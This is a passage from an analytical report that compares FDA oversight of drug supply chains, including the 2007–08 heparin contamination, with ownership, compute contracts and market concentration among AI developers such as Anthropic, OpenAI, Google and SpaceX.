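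Hiring did not solve the problem, because the main pool gained 105 investigators and lost 105 between October 2021 and June 2024. Of those who left, 61 percent took other jobs in the FDA, often for the same pay and with less travel. Investigators may spend up to three-quarters of their time traveling, and officials described one who spent 41 hours in transit to reach an inspection in China. A new investigator needs two or three years of experience before inspecting a foreign plant alone, and 36 percent of the pool lacked that experience.

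GAO recommended a plan to address travel, workload and work-life balance. It still lists the recommendation as open, although the FDA wrote in March 2026 that it was filling posts and looking for ways to reduce individual investigators' workloads.

GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities* (February 2026) reports that FDA staff working on human drugs grew by 10 percent between 2019 and 2023, while inspections fell by more than a third. Money for the agency as a whole was therefore not the obstacle to more inspections. Fees from regulated companies supplied 48 percent of the agency's funding in 2024, up from 23 percent in 2008, and companies negotiate goals in return, such as deadlines for reviewing applications. A regulator can therefore grow without being able to inspect more factories. In 2025 the government announced a cut of about 3,500 FDA staff, and by December it had not published details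 of where the cut would fall.

### The heparin contamination of 2007–08

Hospitals give patients heparin before heart surgery and dialysis to prevent blood clots. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines. Baxter, an American company, sold about half of the heparin in the United States, and its supply chain in China had several stages.

1. Small workshops extracted raw material from the intestines.
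2. Consolidators bought batches from many workshops and mixed them into crude heparin.
3. Changzhou SPL refined the crude heparin into the active ingredient. It was a joint venture between the American company Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL) and a Chinese consolidator, Techpool.
4. Baxter turned the ingredient into finished vials.

By 2007 disease had killed many of China's pigs, and between May and November of that year the price of heparin more than doubled. Someone in the supply chain diluted the heparin with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a modified dietary supplement that cost about $20 a kilogram to make, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin. Pew's *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012) cites an industry insider who estimated the profit at $1 million to $3 million.

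The standard tests didn't detect the adulterant in the heparin. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that the tests measured how well a sample stopped clotting, on the assumption that an impure sample would score lower. The adulterant also stops clotting, so the mixture passed.

Several organizations had a chance to notice that the plant in Changzhou was a risk. The *Staff Testimony* (2008) of the House of Representatives' Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations describes how the FDA missed its chance. When Baxter applied in 2004 to switch to the plant, an FDA chemist selected "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a computer menu instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical". He had entered the right identification numbers, but the software didn't compare them with the name. Because inspectors had visited Changzhou Pharmaceutical in 2002, the FDA approved the switch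 without visiting the SPL plant.

The Chinese drug regulator did not oversee the plant because the authorities had classified it as a chemical factory. Baxter relied on another company's earlier assessment until September 2007, when it sent its own auditors. They raised some problems and later accepted the plant's answers. Five months after the audit, FDA inspectors found that the plant could not show that its process removed impurities and had no adequate system for checking its suppliers. The subcommittee's staff concluded that either Baxter's auditors had done a poor job or the plant had deteriorated very fast. The first seems much more likely, which is a reason for caution about relying on a customer's audit of its own supplier.

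The response was fast once patients fell ill. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010) gives the dates. The FDA heard of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients on 4 January 2008, and within five days the Centers for Disease Control had connected them to Baxter's heparin. Baxter recalled nine batches on 17 January. It then wanted to recall nearly all its heparin, but the FDA asked it to wait because APP, the only other company that could replace the supply, needed time to increase production. Baxter made the larger recall on 29 February. The FDA identified the contaminant on 17 March.

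The subcommittee's staff cited at least 81 deaths, while later reviews cited more than 100 in North America. According to GAO, the FDA could not link any particular death to contaminated heparin because the patients were already very sick and the reports lacked detail.

Nobody identified the culprit either. Two consolidators refused to give FDA inspectors full access, and the FDA recorded both visits as needing no action. Chinese authorities had sealed some companies' heparin, which stopped at least one company from tracing contaminated material to its suppliers. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, a 2019 laboratory study, found that somebody had added the adulterant during the first steps of production. Those steps were the furthest from Baxter and the FDA, which had not inspected any Chinese heparin company in the 20 months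 before the crisis.

Owning the Changzhou plant would probably not have been enough for Baxter to prevent the contamination. SPL owned part of the plant, in partnership with a consolidator next door, but the crude heparin still came from workshops that neither controlled. Baxter would have had to buy the whole supply chain back to the pig intestines, or test for impurities rather than potency. Testing for impurities was far cheaper, and the US body that sets drug standards later adopted such a test. Record-keeping is a stronger argument for integration, since a single owner might have been able to trace a bad batch back to its source.

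### One company that answers to the regulator

The company that begins a drug trial, called its sponsor, answers to the FDA for how the trial runs. FDA rules let the sponsor hand some or all of its duties to a contract research organization (CRO), but only in writing. If it hands over only some, the document must list each one. Any duty missing from the list, such as checking hospital records, stays with the sponsor, even if the sponsor thought the CRO was doing it. A CRO that accepts a duty faces the same penalties as a sponsor for failing to carry it out.

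Manufacturing rules are stricter. A drug company and its contractor normally sign a quality agreement that sets out who tests materials and who investigates faulty batches. The FDA advises that such an agreement doesn't relieve either company of its legal duties, and the drug company must still approve or reject what the contractor makes.

The rule worked fairly well in 2021, when Emergent BioSolutions was making covid vaccine ingredients for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca at one plant in Baltimore. Emergent contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's ingredient with material from AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses. Johnson & Johnson's checks caught the batch before it reached patients.

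The sponsor also has a strong commercial reason to choose its contractors well, because its application must name the plants that will make the drug, and the FDA can hold up the application over concerns about a plant. The FDA reviewed nearly 10,000 applications from fiscal years 2024 and 2025 that required it to assess a plant, and it held up about 12 percent of them for this reason. In more than half of those cases, the plant already had problems when the company named it. The FDA can thus use its power over a sponsor to put pressure on contractors that it rarely visits. A bad plant can also delay applications from several companies at once.

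After the heparin case, Congress extended this responsibility up the supply chain. The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 made drug companies responsible for managing the risks of their raw materials. It also let the FDA treat a drug as illegal if the factory that made it refuses an inspection, a power the agency could have used against the two consolidators.

### Choosing which plants to visit

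Before 2012, the law required the FDA to inspect American drug plants every two years but set no interval for foreign ones. The 2012 act replaced this with a risk-based schedule for all plants. The FDA must consider how dangerous the drug is if something goes wrong, the plant's record of recalls, and the date and findings of its last inspection.

The FDA's drug centre keeps a catalogue of manufacturing plants and scores them with a statistical model. It sends a ranked list to the inspection office, which works down the list as far as staffing allows. Specific complaints and applications for new drugs lead to separate visits.

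Ranking plants by risk doesn't increase the number of inspections. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 plants and can make 220 visits a year. If it visits the 100 riskiest plants every year, it has 120 visits left for the other 900, so each of those gets a visit about once every seven and a half years. This is sensible if the risk scores are accurate, but they can be wrong. The heparin plant made an injectable drug from animal tissue and had never had an FDA inspection, yet it looked safe because the FDA had confused it with another plant.

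Better data should help. Companies must now report how much of each drug they make, and the FDA used these figures in its model for fiscal year 2026. But in October 2025 it had to remind 9,571 registered companies that their reports were missing.

The FDA has also changed how it inspects foreign plants. It used to give them weeks of notice before an inspection and usually relied on the plant for an interpreter. In a pilot programme that began in 2022, it arrives at some Indian and Chinese plants with 72 hours' notice or less. By May 2024 it had started 94 such inspections in India and 16 in China. These inspections need more staff because, for safety, the FDA sends two investigators where it often used to send one. The agency made more unannounced visits to both countries in fiscal year 2026 than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India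 increased in FY 2026*.

In fiscal year 2025, the FDA found problems serious enough for regulatory action in 22 percent of its American inspections and 8 percent of its Chinese ones. Chinese plants might be better, but it seems at least as likely that they had more notice of inspections and so more time to prepare, or that the agency chose its American targets differently.

Testing the drugs themselves doesn't require access to the factory. About 90 percent of American prescriptions are for generics, and the FDA has tested only periodic samples of them. In November 2026 it announced a larger programme, as Roy (2026) reported in *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*. Product testing finds only what chemists think to look for, as the heparin case shows.

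### Using other regulators' inspections

The 2012 act also let the FDA accept inspections by foreign authorities that it judges capable of meeting American requirements. The agency has such agreements with the European Union (since 2017), the UK (2021) and Switzerland (2023). GAO found that the FDA replaced about 100 of its own inspections with European reports in 2019 and almost 200 in 2023.

Reports from countries without such an agreement are much less useful. The FDA has to assess each one separately, and it once received a three-page report with hardly any detail.

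The agreements help the FDA least in India and China, where it most needs help. European authorities inspect plants in both countries, but the FDA used their reports in place of its own visits fewer than five times in 2023. The agreements have also made investigators' jobs harder. Because the FDA now needs fewer trips to Europe, a larger share of its foreign travel is to India and China. The journeys are longer, and the agency says this shift is part of the reason investigators quit.

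### How drugs differ from AI

The FDA's strongest tool is its power to block sales of a new drug until it grants approval. Without that power, the sponsor rule would be much weaker, because the FDA couldn't withhold approval from a company with a bad contractor. AI developers can release a general-purpose model in the United States or the European Union without a regulator's approval, and AI laws divide duties among companies in other ways. A licensing system for AI could copy the sponsor rule fairly directly. Under such a system, Cursor would have had to name Moonshot as its supplier before selling Composer 2, instead of leaving outsiders to work it out.

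Drugs also change little after approval. The tablets a factory makes this year have to match the ones the FDA approved, and a company that wants to change the source of an ingredient has to tell the agency, as Baxter did in 2004. The approval evidence therefore stays relevant for decades. AI companies, by contrast, replace their models every few months, and downstream modifiers can change a model's behaviour within days. A regulator would need to review far more applications than the FDA does if it treated every such change as a new product, but if it ignored the changes, it would soon be relying on tests of models that are no longer sold.

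Drug factories can also be counted. They have addresses, must register, and stay in place long enough for an inspection every four or five years to be useful. Even so, the FDA needs three different counts to describe them, and it once approved the wrong plant. Training a model leaves much less to count. Cursor trained Composer 2 on rented processors in several regions, and an inspector visiting any one of those data centres could not have told from the machines whose model they were training.

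## What AI companies are building, buying and renting

The FDA can list the drug plants it has to visit, but nobody keeps a similar public list for AI, so the best evidence of who owns what comes from the documents companies file when they sell shares. That evidence improved a great deal in 2026 because two frontier developers went public. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A company going public in the United States must publish a prospectus describing its important contracts, main owners and risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders learn about its contracts mostly from its partners and the press.

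### What each developer owns

Buyers have signed AI compute contracts with a total face value of about $1.57 trillion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). OpenAI signed $730.4 billion of that and Anthropic $671.5 billion. Microsoft is third, with only $70.9 billion, since it owns most of the data centres it uses.

The table shows where the main American developers sat on the stack in early December 2026. The last column uses the earlier counting rules, which require a company to meet at least half of its own needs.

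| Company | Owns | Rents or buys, and from whom | Layers owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU chip designs, data centres, Gemini models, Search and the Gemini app | Chip manufacturing from TSMC, design help from Broadcom, GPUs from NVIDIA | 4 |
| Amazon | Trainium chip designs, data centres, Nova models, the Alexa assistant | GPUs from NVIDIA, models from Anthropic | 3 or 4 |
| Microsoft | Data centres, MAI models, Copilot, some chip designs | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPUs from NVIDIA, extra capacity from CoreWeave and others | 3 |
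| Meta | Data centres, its own models, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, some chip designs | GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD, extra capacity from CoreWeave and others | 3 |
| SpaceX | Data centres, Grok models, the Grok app, Grok Build | GPUs from NVIDIA, models from OpenAI and Anthropic | 3 |
| OpenAI | GPT models, ChatGPT, Codex, one new chip design | Compute from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others | 2 |
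| Anthropic | Claude models, the Claude app, Claude Code | Compute from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, chips from Broadcom, buildings from several landlords | 2 |

Amazon's count is uncertain because the company doesn't publish how much of its AI work runs on Trainium. In China, Alibaba comes closest to Google's position, with its own chip designer, cloud, Qwen models and apps.

OpenAI and Anthropic own the fewest layers but have signed 89 percent of the contracts. They have the closest ties to their suppliers of any developers in the table, and counting only the layers a developer owns leaves out these ties. Owning the machines is also expensive. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

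### Anthropic's compute commitments

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and left the total of its spending commitments blank. Reporters calculated their own totals, which is why so many different numbers are in circulation.

The best-known figure for Anthropic's planned spending on compute is $542 billion to $567 billion, from Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It adds $417 billion in signed deals to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for computing on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. But Anthropic leaves that estimate out of its own table of commitments, and the payments depend on how much capacity arrives and at what price.

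Forlini also dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which can't be right. On that date Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of minimum purchases and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic signed its large contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX between March and May 2026. By 30 June the minimum purchases had grown to $265.6 billion and the unstarted leases to $321.4 billion.

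Anthropic supplied the missing figure a week after its first filing, in an amendment of 2 November that put purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A second amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). That is a better figure to use than the $542–567 billion range, which was out of date within a week.

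Anthropic may not pay all of it. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion in arrangements that can be terminated or that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion a quarter.

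Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments than it has. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has said that Anthropic plans its purchases around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile. The mismatch also gives Anthropic a reason to sell its own applications, since customers probably find it harder to drop a product their staff use every day than a model behind another company's product.

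### Suppliers that invest, compete and buy

The largest firm commitments are to three hyperscalers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum spending of $121.3 billion with Google until 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon until 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft until 2033. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, but it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

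All three companies hold shares in Anthropic, buy its models, and sell AI models or products that compete with its own. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they could put their own need for compute first and learn about its business from its orders.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic also receives money from companies it pays. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March agreement and offered up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions that include revenue targets. Amazon bought $5 billion and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of compute capacity. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans and can recover some of them by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements.

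This is quasi-integration through shares, loans and long contracts, but none of the suppliers controls Anthropic. The contracts limit Amazon to 12 percent of the company and Google to 14.99 percent, unless the investor waives its own limit. Their shares carry almost no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, and that a trust with no financial interest elects most of the directors.

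The stakes only partly weaken a supplier's motive to shut Anthropic out. An investor with 12 percent of a rival bears 12 cents of each dollar of value the rival loses, and the investor's own products may gain more than that. Anthropic is better protected by its software, which it spent years building to move work among four families of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD). This makes it less exposed to hold-up by any one supplier.

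### SpaceX as a competitor and a landlord

SpaceX became a frontier developer in February 2026 by absorbing xAI, which had merged with the social network X a year earlier. The deal also gave SpaceX ownership of X, which supplies both data and users.

It also rents compute to a rival. In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in Memphis, according to Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal*. Either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. By October the two had expanded it to as much as $120.5 billion, all for NVIDIA-based capacity. Payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

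The $120.5 billion is a maximum, because either company can leave early. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that each can give notice on one of their two agreements from January 2027 and on the other from March. If SpaceX gave notice on both as soon as it could, payments would stop by the end of May. Six months at the full rate, from December to May, would come to $18.6 billion.

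Anthropic usually arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so it could not replace the capacity that quickly. A competitor that can withdraw its capacity on 90 days' notice is therefore in a strong position to ask for more money. Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and told investors that it costs much more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. It gave this expense as one of the two main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million.

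SpaceX would also suffer if the arrangement ended, because Anthropic's yearly payments equal about 63 percent of SpaceX's revenue, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The contracts are also evidence that integrated companies will not always deny computing capacity to their rivals. SpaceX had enough capacity to sell and preferred the income, though it might decide differently if Grok needed those GPUs.

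### Anthropic Direct

In November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced "a $50 billion investment" in data centres with Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, though readers of the announcement could reasonably conclude that it was going to own the data centres.

The plan, which Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, works through leases.

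1. A partner secures the land, the power supply and the building.
2. Anthropic signs a long lease, often before it has chosen the chips. The partner can show this lease to lenders to raise the construction money.
3. Anthropic leases the chips separately and later. Its equipment leases with Broadcom, the chip designer, run for five years.
4. The partner runs the site on Anthropic's behalf.

The investment companies Macquarie and GIC will own and fund a group of American sites, according to Dina's *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (2026). TeraWulf will lease Anthropic a campus in Kentucky for 20 years for $19 billion, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026). Some of the power arrangements also last 20 years, and Anthropic pays uncapped fuel costs, so it will still be paying for some sites several generations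 of chips from now.

Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and lends it part of the rent. The leases come to $161.2 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Under an agreement in the exhibits to Anthropic's prospectus, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and left the note outstanding for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

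Fortune's headline on the plan was that Anthropic would set up its own data centres, while Global Data Center Hub described a lab that rents its chips, buildings and power. Quasi-integration is the most accurate term, because Anthropic decides what goes into the sites and bears much of the risk that a long-term owner would, but other companies own them. The change also matters for oversight, because a landlord may know only how much electricity the building uses, less than a cloud company can see.

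### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

On 24 June 2026 OpenAI and Broadcom announced Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI has designed for itself. It is for inference, or running models after training. OpenAI described it as an extension of its "full-stack platform, from products to models and now to chips", and reported that early tests showed substantially better performance per watt than the best existing chips.

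OpenAI owns less of this chain than the phrase suggests. It developed the chip with Broadcom, and data centre partners such as Microsoft will install it from the end of 2026, according to ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026). Jalapeño is tapered integration because OpenAI will still need other companies' chips for training, and it covers only the design part of the chip layer.

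The project makes sense at OpenAI's scale. If each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a one-gigawatt site holds 500,000 of them, well past the break-even point in most of the earlier cases. OpenAI also says that its models helped it get from design to production in nine months. If that speed is repeatable, designing chips will become cheaper for companies with strong models, and more of them will try it.

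OpenAI has also tied itself to outside chip designers. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly 10 percent of the company, as OpenAI deploys six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. Suppliers don't usually give customers a stake in themselves, but this is still quasi-integration.

### Google's chips in rivals' hands

Google is the most integrated developer in the table, but it sells its chips to companies whose models compete with Gemini. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs. The estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for 2028 to 2031 is for more TPUs, from Google and other providers.

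Outside investors have started to finance these chips too. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before Anthropic filed, describes a debt deal of about $36 billion in which a company created for the purpose would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. At the time, no one had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

Selling to rivals spreads the cost of designing the chip. If a design costs $2 billion and Google uses one million chips itself, the design cost is $2,000 per chip. Selling another million to outsiders cuts that to $1,000. Google also gains if Anthropic does well, because it owns shares in the company. Selling chips to Anthropic strengthens a competitor in the model layer, but Google has evidently decided that the benefits are worth it.

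Google's TPU sales could make the chip layer less concentrated by giving NVIDIA's customers an alternative, but they don't make Google any less integrated. Like the integrated chip makers of the early 1980s, Google could put its own needs first when capacity runs short. Anthropic has reduced this risk for itself with contracts for future TPUs, but a small application company has no such contract.

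### The loosening of the Microsoft–OpenAI tie

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized as a more conventional company. Microsoft was left with about 27 percent of OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The two companies changed their agreement again in April 2026, so Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud.

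About 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. In AIStockWire's ledger of signed contracts, Microsoft's $250 billion is about a third of OpenAI's total, Oracle has about $300 billion, and Amazon has most of the rest. The 81 percent covers past costs and the ledger covers future purchases, but the difference is large enough that OpenAI is probably becoming less dependent on Microsoft.

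Microsoft has diversified too, by training models of its own and buying from Anthropic.

People who think AI is fragmenting point to the end of exclusivity between Microsoft and OpenAI, while people who expect integration can point to Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI and one of the largest purchase contracts ever signed. The two companies were quasi-integrated before 2025 and still are, but each can now withstand a dispute with the other and so has less need to own it.

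### Model companies that sell applications

Model developers have entered the application layer mostly by building their own products, such as ChatGPT, Codex and Claude Code. This is integration by ownership without any acquisition, so a list of mergers would miss it.

AI developers' attempts to buy application companies have had messy results. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding software, for about $3 billion. Anthropic then cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The deal collapsed in July, reportedly in part because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have given Microsoft rights to Windsurf's technology. Google paid about $2.4 billion to license that technology and hire Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, without taking any shares.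 Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest of Windsurf.

Google therefore got much of what an owner would want, but a count of ownership changes would include only Cognition's purchase, a horizontal merger between two application companies. The case also shows that a tie in one layer can block a merger in another, since OpenAI's contract with a cloud company limited its freedom to buy an application company.

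Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that a listed Anthropic may buy software companies to build Claude into their products and block other models. Anthropic now has the money to do this, but blocking other models would drive away customers who want a choice, and SpaceX made an effort to keep rivals' models in Grok Build after buying Cursor. Anthropic seems likely to buy more companies, but less likely to make their products exclusive to Claude.

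### Models that labs keep for themselves

A developer can keep its best model for internal use or offer it only to a few chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both choices push the industry towards integration because independent application companies can't buy the best model on the open market. They have to accept a weaker model, become one of the chosen customers, or join a company that has a strong one. Meanwhile, the developer's own product teams may already have the best model.

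Internal use is the most complete form of integration, because the lab makes the model, uses it and keeps all the benefit. This matters most if the model speeds up AI research. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the definition in its safety policy of research progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows when a lab profits from delaying a model's release. Suppose a lab could earn $2 billion a month by selling a new model but keeps it in-house for three months, giving up $6 billion. If using the model internally brings the next one forward by two months, and each month of lead is worth $4 billion, the lab gains $8 billion, which is $2 billion more than it gave up. If each month of lead is worth only $2 billion, the lab gains $4 billion and loses $2 billion overall. In practice, the value of a lead is the hardest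 of these figures to estimate.

Compute contracts, however, give labs a reason to release models sooner. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year average nearly $6 billion a month, and it has to sell a great deal of model access to pay for them. A long delay would also give a rival time to release something as good. Labs with heavy fixed costs are therefore more likely to withhold a model for weeks or months than for years, unless safety concerns or a very large research gain justify waiting.

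Selective access can also follow existing business ties. The first organizations to get Mythos Preview included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and NVIDIA, all of which supply Anthropic or invest in it. This isn't good evidence of favouritism, because the stated purpose was to let them find and fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools, and any sensible list for that purpose would include most of these companies. But some of the companies best placed to compete with Anthropic's customers did see the model first.

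### What filings and press reports leave out

Public filings have gaps even when every company follows the rules. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 relationships, counting an investment and a supply contract with the same company separately. Both companies named each other in only four. Anthropic alone named the other company in eight, the partner alone did so in four, and neither did in the remaining two. Anyone who read only the prospectus would miss six, including an $11.6 billion contract with the cloud company Akamai.

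Partners usually name Anthropic when the deal is large relative to their own revenue. Akamai's contract is worth about 39 percent of its revenue each year, so it named Anthropic. Google's contract is worth about 4 percent of the yearly revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, which refers only to "a private company". An overseer could therefore find it harder to trace contracts with the largest suppliers than with small ones.

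The law also lets companies black out terms that they treat as private and consider immaterial to investors. Anthropic removed the prices of its chips, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity targets tied to Amazon's. These terms would best show how much power a supplier has over Anthropic.

Even the numbers companies publish can conflict. On 30 September, Amazon valued its convertible Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because the holder and the issuer use different methods, but nobody has explained the $15.7 billion gap.

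Companies can also drop figures between drafts. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier version of the filing put the cost of SpaceX's first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. The article concludes that the Anthropic contract could repay SpaceX's spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. That seems far too fast, because the $2.7 million probably covers only the buildings and power equipment. A megawatt powers several hundred GPUs, which would cost well over that amount by themselves.

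Press reports are quicker but harder to compare. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* reported on talks that may never produce a contract. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* puts Anthropic's data centre leasing deals at $530 billion, much more than the $321.4 billion of unstarted leases on 30 June. The difference could come from newer deals, a broader definition or both.

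Financial documents also leave out most of what a safety examiner would want to know. Anthropic reports its spending on serving customers separately from its spending on research and development, but an examiner could not tell from these figures which models ran in which data centre, or how much of the research budget went to running models that only the company could use.

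## Measurements of concentration in the AI industry

Company filings contain details of individual contracts, but they can't show whether a layer of the industry is becoming more concentrated. Two recent measurements of concentration seem to conflict. The OECD found that a growing number of companies compete to sell language models, while Cen and colleagues concluded that the network of AI companies is highly concentrated and becoming more so. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what they counted.

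### More developers and cheaper models

In its June 2026 brief, the OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of models on sale rose from 22 to 453. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period.

The OECD also tracks what it calls the AI economic frontier. Each month it finds the cheapest model that reaches each level of quality, as scored by a mix of common benchmarks. A developer is on the frontier if it makes one of those models. The number of developers on the frontier rose from 2 to 8 over three years, and a model usually stays there for only a few months.

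A developer can reach this frontier with a weak model that is very cheap, so some of the eight may have models well behind the best. The counts also ignore market share, so the OECD would still count 47 developers if one of them had 90 percent of the customers. The OECD concedes that data on market shares is hard to obtain.

The OECD relies on 2023 market shares for chips and cloud services, and reports that the three largest cloud providers held 74 percent of the world market. It considers both layers structurally concentrated. It warns that the model layer could become concentrated too if chip and cloud companies favour their partners, or if developers offer their best models only to selected customers.

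### How the indices work

The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every company's market share. With shares in percent, a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25², or 2,500. American competition authorities treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Some researchers write shares as fractions, so a monopoly scores 1 and four equal companies score 0.25. The reciprocal of the fractional score is the number of equal companies that would produce it, here 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, so a higher reciprocal means less concentration.

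The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the companies' shares are. It is the average gap between the shares of all pairs of companies, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if all companies have equal shares and approaches 1 if one company out of many has everything. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) explains that the HHI mostly reflects the leaders' shares, while the Gini coefficient depends on the whole distribution.

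The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a market has ten companies. The largest has a 28 percent share and the other nine have 8 percent each. Twenty newcomers then win 1 percent each, and each of the original ten loses two percentage points.

| | Ten companies | Thirty companies |
|---|---|---|
| Largest company's share | 28% | 26% |
| HHI | 1,360 | 1,020 |
| Reciprocal of the HHI | 7.4 | 9.8 |
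| Gini coefficient | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Share of the top 10% of companies | 28% | 38% |

Every established company lost market share, and the HHI fell. But the Gini coefficient almost tripled, because twenty tiny companies had entered the market. The share of the top 10 percent rose because that group now contains three of thirty companies instead of one of ten.

### A network built from news and press releases

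Cen and colleagues built their dataset in four steps.

1. They chose 36 model providers as starting points, ranging from OpenAI and Google to much smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha and Reka.
2. For each provider and each month since November 2022, their software searched Google for the provider's name together with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition". It collected up to 60 results per provider per month.
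3. A language model read each page twice and listed the relationships it described. It labelled each one by type (such as investment, ownership or supply), direction and status.
4. The researchers merged different names for the same organization, dropped organizations that appeared fewer than three times, and counted repeated reports of the same relationship only once a month. This left 4,520 organizations and 37,472 links.

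To check the language model's work, the researchers compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with the original pages. Forty-five were right in every detail they checked. They could not check another four, and in the last the model had recorded an established relationship as only proposed. This is a good result, but the sample is small, so the true error rate could still be about 10 percent. The check also can't measure how many relationships the model missed.

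The table covers established links between companies. A company's "share" here is its share of the links.

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Top 10% of companies' share | HHI | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Whole network | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |

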